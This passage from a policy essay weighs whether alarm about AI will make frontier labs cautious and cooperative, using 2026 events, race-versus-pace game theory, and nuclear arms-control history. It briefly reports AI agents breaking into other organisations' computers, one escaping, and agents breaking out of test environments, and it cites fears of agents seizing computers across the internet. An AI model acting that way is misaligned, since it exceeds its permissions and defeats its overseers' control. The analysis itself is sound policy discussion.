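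None of this strictly contradicts the calls for pacing. Amodei had warned that progress would "still seem fast", and a company that slows its research in September may have older work to release in November. But nobody outside the companies could yet see a slowdown. If pacing is compatible with a new model every few weeks, its supporters need to say what evidence would show that companies aren't doing it.

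Anthropic attracted the sharpest criticism. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The signatories, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited its retreat in February. Amodei partly conceded the point that month in his second essay. He argued that Anthropic can best pull other companies towards safer practices when it is ahead, but accepted that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He still considered stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that Anthropic was racing to superintelligence to lead a race on safety, and so was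 encouraging others to join both races. He thought this was not worth it because Anthropic's own safety standards were still far too low.

OpenAI has a similar problem. On the day its president signed the Accord, it announced products meant to make AI more capable and independent. As Basu notes, the New York Times reported during the launch that the company's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before OpenAI's models started breaking into other organisations' computers. If that is right, some people at OpenAI were alarmed well before the company acted on their concerns.

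The White House wanted AI to expand quickly. In July 2025 Trump had signed an executive order to speed up permits for data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. On the morning of the Accord he promised not to "stifle" the technology. But on 3 November 2026 voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents talked mostly about electricity bills, water and pollution, so the votes are weak evidence that people fear powerful AI.

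Washington's clearest new binding rule in these months was about China. Since 19 November it has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Congress was considering stricter controls in early December. One can defend these rules as a safety measure, since they slow down some of the companies in the race. Amodei in effect makes this argument. He wants to keep the controls while also negotiating with China, and he thinks a secure American lead would give American companies time to be careful. But the rule is a case of a government restraining its rival, while Sutskever predicted that competitors would help each other, which is harder.

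### What caused the change

Amodei said two things had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. This is close to what Sutskever meant by AI feeling powerful to its builders. The second, the Hugging Face break-in, was a warning shot.

The break-in alarmed Amodei partly because of how powerful AI was becoming, so it is hard to separate the effect of AI's power from the effect of its misbehaviour. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He might have dismissed the same misbehaviour by weak agents as a bug, and it is unclear whether powerful agents that behaved well would have worried him enough to write the essay.

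In the first days of June, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI and OpenAI proposed a federal framework for governing it, according to Khan (2026) in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. By early July the government was already asking companies to hold models back because of what those models could do. So AI's power alone was enough to produce proposals and some restrictions. The embedded evaluators, OpenAI's pause, the Accord and the hotline all came after the break-in. OpenAI paused because another agent had escaped, and the Accord's signatories specifically promised to stop their models from hacking. This suggests that incidents, more than a sense of AI's power, turned concern into actions that required sacrifice. But AI was also stronger in September than in June, so the timing can't show which had more effect.

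If seeing AI's power is enough to make companies cautious, caution should grow as AI improves, even if nothing goes wrong. If companies need an accident first, Sutskever's argument depends on people surviving the first serious one. Self-interest could also explain the companies' caution. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for recklessness could put off investors and invite lawsuits.

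### How the predictions have done

The table scores the five predictions from Sutskever's 2025 interview against events up to early December 2026. "Partly" means that real change occurred, but less than he predicted.

| Prediction | Main evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI feels powerful to its builders, and ordinary people feel its economic effects | Staff and chief executives said they were alarmed by AI's progress; the events here reveal little about ordinary people | Builders: yes. Public: open |
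| All frontier companies become much more cautious | OpenAI paused training and Anthropic took in evaluators; for Google, Meta and xAI the evidence is mostly statements and signatures | Partly |
| Fierce competitors collaborate on safety well beyond the 2025 tests | Rivals backed embedded evaluators and promised regular meetings; shared limits are still a proposal | Partly |
| Governments and the public want to do something | The Accord, the hotline and California's suit clear the low bar; there is little new binding safety law | Yes, but weakly |
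| Companies converge on aims for the first superintelligence and find a way to talk | They agreed to meet on safety standards, but not on what a superintelligence should care about | Talking: yes. Aims: no |

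## Why alarm may not lead to cooperation

Even if companies and governments grow cautious, they may not cooperate. Many people at AI companies are afraid of AI and go on building it. In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, Thompson (2026) asked why people would build something they think could destroy the world. One reason may be that a company gains little by stopping alone.

### Racing or pacing

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when fear leads to cooperation. In this illustration, which uses made-up numbers, two companies compete for profits and influence worth V, and each chooses to race or to pace. If they make the same choice, each gets half the prize. If only one races, that company gets all of it. Racing may also cause a disaster in which each company loses D. The probability of disaster is 0 if both pace, 0.2 if one races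 and 0.25 if both race.

A company's expected payoff is its share of the prize, V, minus the probability of disaster times the loss it would suffer in one, D. Suppose V = 10, D = 20 and the probability of disaster is 0.2 when only one company races. The company that races can expect 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6, while its careful rival can expect 0 − 0.2 × 20 = −4.

| Prize and cost of disaster | Both pace (each) | Lone racer | Lone pacer | Both race (each) | Best choice |
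|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V = 10, D = 20 | 5 | 6 | −4 | 0 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| V = 10, D = 40 | 5 | 2 | −8 | −5 | Do what the rival does |
| V = 10, D = 120 | 5 | −14 | −24 | −25 | Pace, whatever the rival does |
| V = 20, D = 40 | 10 | 12 | −8 | 0 | Race, whatever the rival does |

When the prize is 10 and a disaster costs 20, both companies race and end up with nothing, though they could have had 5 each if both had paced. When a disaster costs 40, a company that expects its rival to pace should pace too, and get 5 instead of 2. But if it expects its rival to race, it should race, because losing 5 is better than losing 8. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate only if it trusts the other to do so. When a disaster costs 120, pacing is best even if the rival races.

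Sutskever in effect predicts that the harm from a disaster (D) will rise as people feel AI's power. But the prize (V) will probably rise too, since an AI strong enough to be frightening can also do a lot of profitable work. If V doubles from 10 to 20 while D doubles from 20 to 40, every payoff doubles and racing is still always the better choice.

The companies' incentives depend only on the ratio of D to V. A company gains half the prize by racing instead of pacing, whatever its rival does. Racing also adds 0.2 × D in expected losses if the rival paces, but only 0.05 × D if the rival races, because the rival has then already created most of the danger. So whatever the rival does, racing is better when D is less than 2.5 times V, and pacing is better when D is more than 10 times V. AI that feels more powerful therefore encourages caution only if it makes fear grow faster than ambition. Noy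 and Zhang's experiment with ChatGPT left people both more concerned and more excited about automation, which suggests that fear and ambition can easily grow together.

The companies may also disagree about the danger. Suppose the prize is worth 10, and one company thinks a disaster would mean a loss of 40 while the other thinks it would mean a loss of 20. The less worried company will race whatever the other does, and if the more worried one knows this, it will race too. One unconvinced company can therefore keep a race going, so it matters that Sutskever predicted a change in *all* AI companies.

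### Fear without cooperation

Sutskever blames much of today's behaviour on a failure to imagine future AI. In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which nobody makes that mistake. Each team has a skill level and chooses how much safety work to do, on a scale from 0 to 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the other teams.

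A team with no enmity toward its rivals doesn't mind who wins, so it has no reason to cut safety. Greater enmity and additional teams can make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more to winning than skill does. The danger also grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that sees a rival close behind knows it has to cut corners to stay ahead.

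The teams in this model all understand the danger perfectly and still cut safety, so more alarm would not help them. Reducing the enmity between them would help, and OpenAI's old promise to assist a careful leader was in effect an attempt to do that. But the model leaves out most of what Sutskever is counting on, because its teams run a single race, can't negotiate and have no government above them. It therefore shows that well-informed people can race towards a disaster they fear, but not that frightened companies could not reach an agreement.

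The leaders of real AI companies were also afraid early on. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that they were giving the same warnings before they had AI companies. This is a good answer to the commentators he was addressing, who think the warnings are a ploy to raise share prices or get competitors banned. But it is awkward for Sutskever's prediction, because fear did not stop these leaders from starting AI companies. Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he and Sutskever helped found OpenAI at the end of that year. Sutskever could reply that this early fear came from arguments, which he thinks affect people much less than seeing AI does.

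By September 2026, though, some AI builders were alarmed by results in their own labs. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, expected AI to be improving itself within a few years. According to the summary of his position in *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but it can't solve the problem alone. It needs wider measures, including international coordination, to enforce commitments to formal safety standards. One would expect this position from a company in an assurance game, because Pachocki is afraid enough to want cooperation but doesn't think fear will make everyone keep to it.

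Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, has described how poor security could prevent even a frightened company from slowing down. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he argued that companies should pause further progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligence while AI was rapidly improving itself. Although the American companies would feel AI's power, they would then have a competitor they don't trust and be unable to slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong.

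### Waiting for a fire alarm

People can also fail to act together because each is watching what the others do. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked male students at Columbia University to fill in questionnaires in a waiting room, then let smoke in through a vent in the wall. Of the 24 students who waited alone, 18 reported the smoke within the six minutes the experiment lasted. Ten others each sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, and only one of the ten reported it.

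Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three ordinary students. Someone reported the smoke in only three of the groups. If each student had been as likely to report it as a student who was alone, someone would have reported it in about 98% of the groups. Many of those who didn't report it said afterwards that they had taken the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. The samples were small, but the differences were very large.

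Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied this result to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argued that smoke seeping under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but an alarm assures people that nobody will think them foolish for leaving. He expected no equivalent for AGI, partly because even inventors misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew two years later. Yudkowsky wrote that people who wait for an unmistakable sign will wait until it is "too late to help much, in the best case", in a passage quoted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

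If Yudkowsky is right, Sutskever has mistaken evidence of danger for a shared signal to act. Stronger AI gives everyone more evidence, but each person may still see colleagues calmly at work and decide that there is no danger.

The AI researcher Grace replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She took him to mean that no development will make it common knowledge that alarm about AGI is socially acceptable. Common knowledge means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. She doubted that people need a single such event. Societies have acted on climate change and other dangers without one, as evidence accumulated, experts argued in public and a few people were willing to go first.

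The events of 2026 support Yudkowsky's account of how people behave in groups, but they also support Grace's more hopeful conclusion. Thompson describes how dozens of politicians called for new AI safety rules after an Anthropic researcher resigned over the danger. The resignation let people see someone act on the danger, though AI was no stronger than the day before. The letter from 1,134 AI company employees probably had a similar effect, because it showed each signer that many colleagues were worried too.

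*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation between the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, has the subtitle "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." This follows naturally from Sutskever's view, since people who pause early will not have seen the AI that is supposed to persuade them. But waiting also makes cooperation harder, because as AI improves, the potential gains from it grow along with the alarm, and less time is left to reach an agreement.

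### After a warning shot

Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, argued in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) that even an AI accident, as opposed to a display of power, probably wouldn't get governments to coordinate. He had earlier advised people worried about AI to practise on pandemics by trying to get governments to ban gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens in ways that can make them more infectious or deadly, usually to learn how to fight them. Few people profit from this research, and a pandemic had just killed millions and cost trillions of dollars. Soares reasoned that if governments couldn't coordinate on a ban even then, they wouldn't coordinate on AI, which has enormous economic forces behind it and a danger that is harder to explain.

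Soares wrote this a year before Sutskever's TED talk, but he was arguing against nearly the same prediction, that "people will wake up as the cliff-edge comes more clearly into view". He thought anyone who relied on it had to explain why sensible advisers would have so much more influence in 2041 than in 2021.

Several people who replied to Soares thought he put too much weight on one example. Governments can fail at an easy problem and succeed at a harder one, and they have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons even though many countries had strong reasons to want them. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and could pressure their allies. One commenter recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg concluding that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them". In the two-company example, this means that cooperation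 is easy when V is small.

Another person replied, under a copy of Soares's post on a different forum, that a warning shot might lead AI companies to slow down even if governments did nothing. This partly happened after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI paused training. Soares was writing mainly about governments, so the pause doesn't refute him, but it shows that his argument covers only half of Sutskever's prediction.

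The facts behind his example have also changed since 2022. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* described President Trump as "poised to ban" gain-of-function research, and in May 2025 he ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function experiments. The American government did respond, but it took about five years, which is a very long time at AI's current rate of progress. The pause also applied only to US federal funding, whereas Soares had a global ban in mind.

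A post on the same forum network, *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, argues that COVID is the wrong comparison because most people saw it as a natural disaster, whereas they could blame a company for an AI disaster. The post's preferred example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which has not been conclusively linked to any deaths but led to rules that made new American reactors too expensive to build. The contrast with COVID is persuasive, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how quickly a government can find someone to blame. The Three Mile Island example is less persuasive because American utilities had already lost much of their interest in new reactors before the accident.

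Three Mile Island also led to regulation rather than international cooperation. The United States could prevent meltdowns at home without other countries' agreement. One reader noted that the military use of nuclear power largely escaped the restrictions. If an AI accident had a similar result, governments might shut down the most advanced companies while projects abroad or in secret kept building the most dangerous AI, no more cautiously than before.

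### Hiroshima and Cuba

The early history of nuclear weapons includes one clear failure to cooperate and one partial success. The bomb's power was obvious after the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's new atomic energy commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear work, starting with mining. The authority would have inspectors, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

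The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first and refused to give up its veto. The commission approved the Baruch Plan that December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet agreement the plan was useless. About two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin had set up a crash programme to build a bomb, and his scientists tested one in 1949.

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The following June they agreed to set up a hotline between their capitals. In August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

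Both episodes began with great alarm, so alarm alone can't explain why the second went better. One difference is what each side feared. In 1945 only the United States had the bomb, and Stalin's obvious remedy for his fear of the Americans was to get his own. By 1962 both countries had large arsenals, and their leaders had just seen how a war neither wanted might begin.

The two proposals also differed in how much each side had to give up and how easily each could check on the other. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and give up its chance of a bomb while the Americans still had theirs. The test ban required little of either side, and each could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away. Underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes. Negotiators had tried to ban those too, but couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow each year, so the treaty left them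 out. The hotline and the treaty reduced the danger of accidents and the fallout from tests, but both countries went on testing underground and building more warheads.

The two cases suggest that people are more likely to cooperate when they fear a shared accident than when they fear a rival's strength, though two cases can't show which difference mattered most. AI produces both kinds of fear. Agents that break out of a test environment are everyone's problem, but a Chinese official who watches an American model find flaws in software may well conclude that China needs a better one. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how soon superintelligence will arrive, but both think the United States should stop antagonising China if safety will require a global treaty.

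Checking compliance may also be harder with AI than with atmospheric nuclear tests. The largest data centres are difficult to hide, but a better training method doesn't release radioactive debris that other countries can detect.

### When self-interest is enough

Sutskever's best answer to this is that self-interest will be enough once people feel the danger strongly. A company that expects to lose control of a superintelligence gains nothing by building it first. In the example, when the loss from a disaster is 120, each company paces because racing is bad for it, even if it doesn't trust the others.

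He could add that the example makes racing look too attractive, because a lone racer takes everything. Sutskever told Patel that several very powerful AIs would most likely appear at roughly the same time. If so, a lone racer may gain much less. Suppose it gets 7 of the 10 and its careful rival gets 3. With D at only 20, a company whose rival paces gets 5 from pacing and 3 from racing. The companies are then in an assurance game at a level of danger that previously made both of them race.

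Careful companies may also have commercial advantages. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good, but worries that some candidates praise a practice only because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Rivals can copy a safety practice without trusting one another, which makes Sutskever's prediction easier to believe for practices that cost little.

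His answer is weaker for the most serious danger. In the example, pacing against a racer is worthwhile at D = 120 only because a second racer raises the probability of disaster from 0.2 to 0.25. If one reckless company were enough to raise it to 0.25, a careful company would gain no safety by pacing and would do better to race, however terrible the disaster. A superintelligence that escapes control may be a danger of this kind, since a single one could cause the disaster. Fear could still persuade the careful company to seek an agreement, but fear alone wouldn't give it a reason to pace.

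An agreement needs verification, a way for each side to check what the other is doing. With V at 10 and D at 40, a company should pace if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to pace. Further alarm can lower this threshold to about 22% by raising D to 60. But if V also rises to 15, the threshold returns to 50%, so the extra alarm makes no difference.

Verification can work even if fear doesn't outgrow the prize. Suppose each company can see at once when the other starts to race, and can immediately do the same. Then neither can race alone, so either both pace or both race. Pacing is better for both whenever D is above zero, including the case where D was 20 and racing was always the better choice without verification. In practice, a company would have to discover the cheating before its rival gained a decisive lead, and be able to catch up. Still, once companies are frightened enough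 to want an agreement, a good way to check on one another will probably do more for cooperation than another frightening model.

In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams become more dangerous when they learn how capable their rivals are. Inspectors should therefore tell competitors whether a company is keeping its commitments, but reveal as little as possible about how good its next AI model is. Embedded evaluators could do this, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, says only that OpenAI is allowing "at least some form" of them. The planned hotline between Washington and Beijing would not let either government check whether the other was racing.
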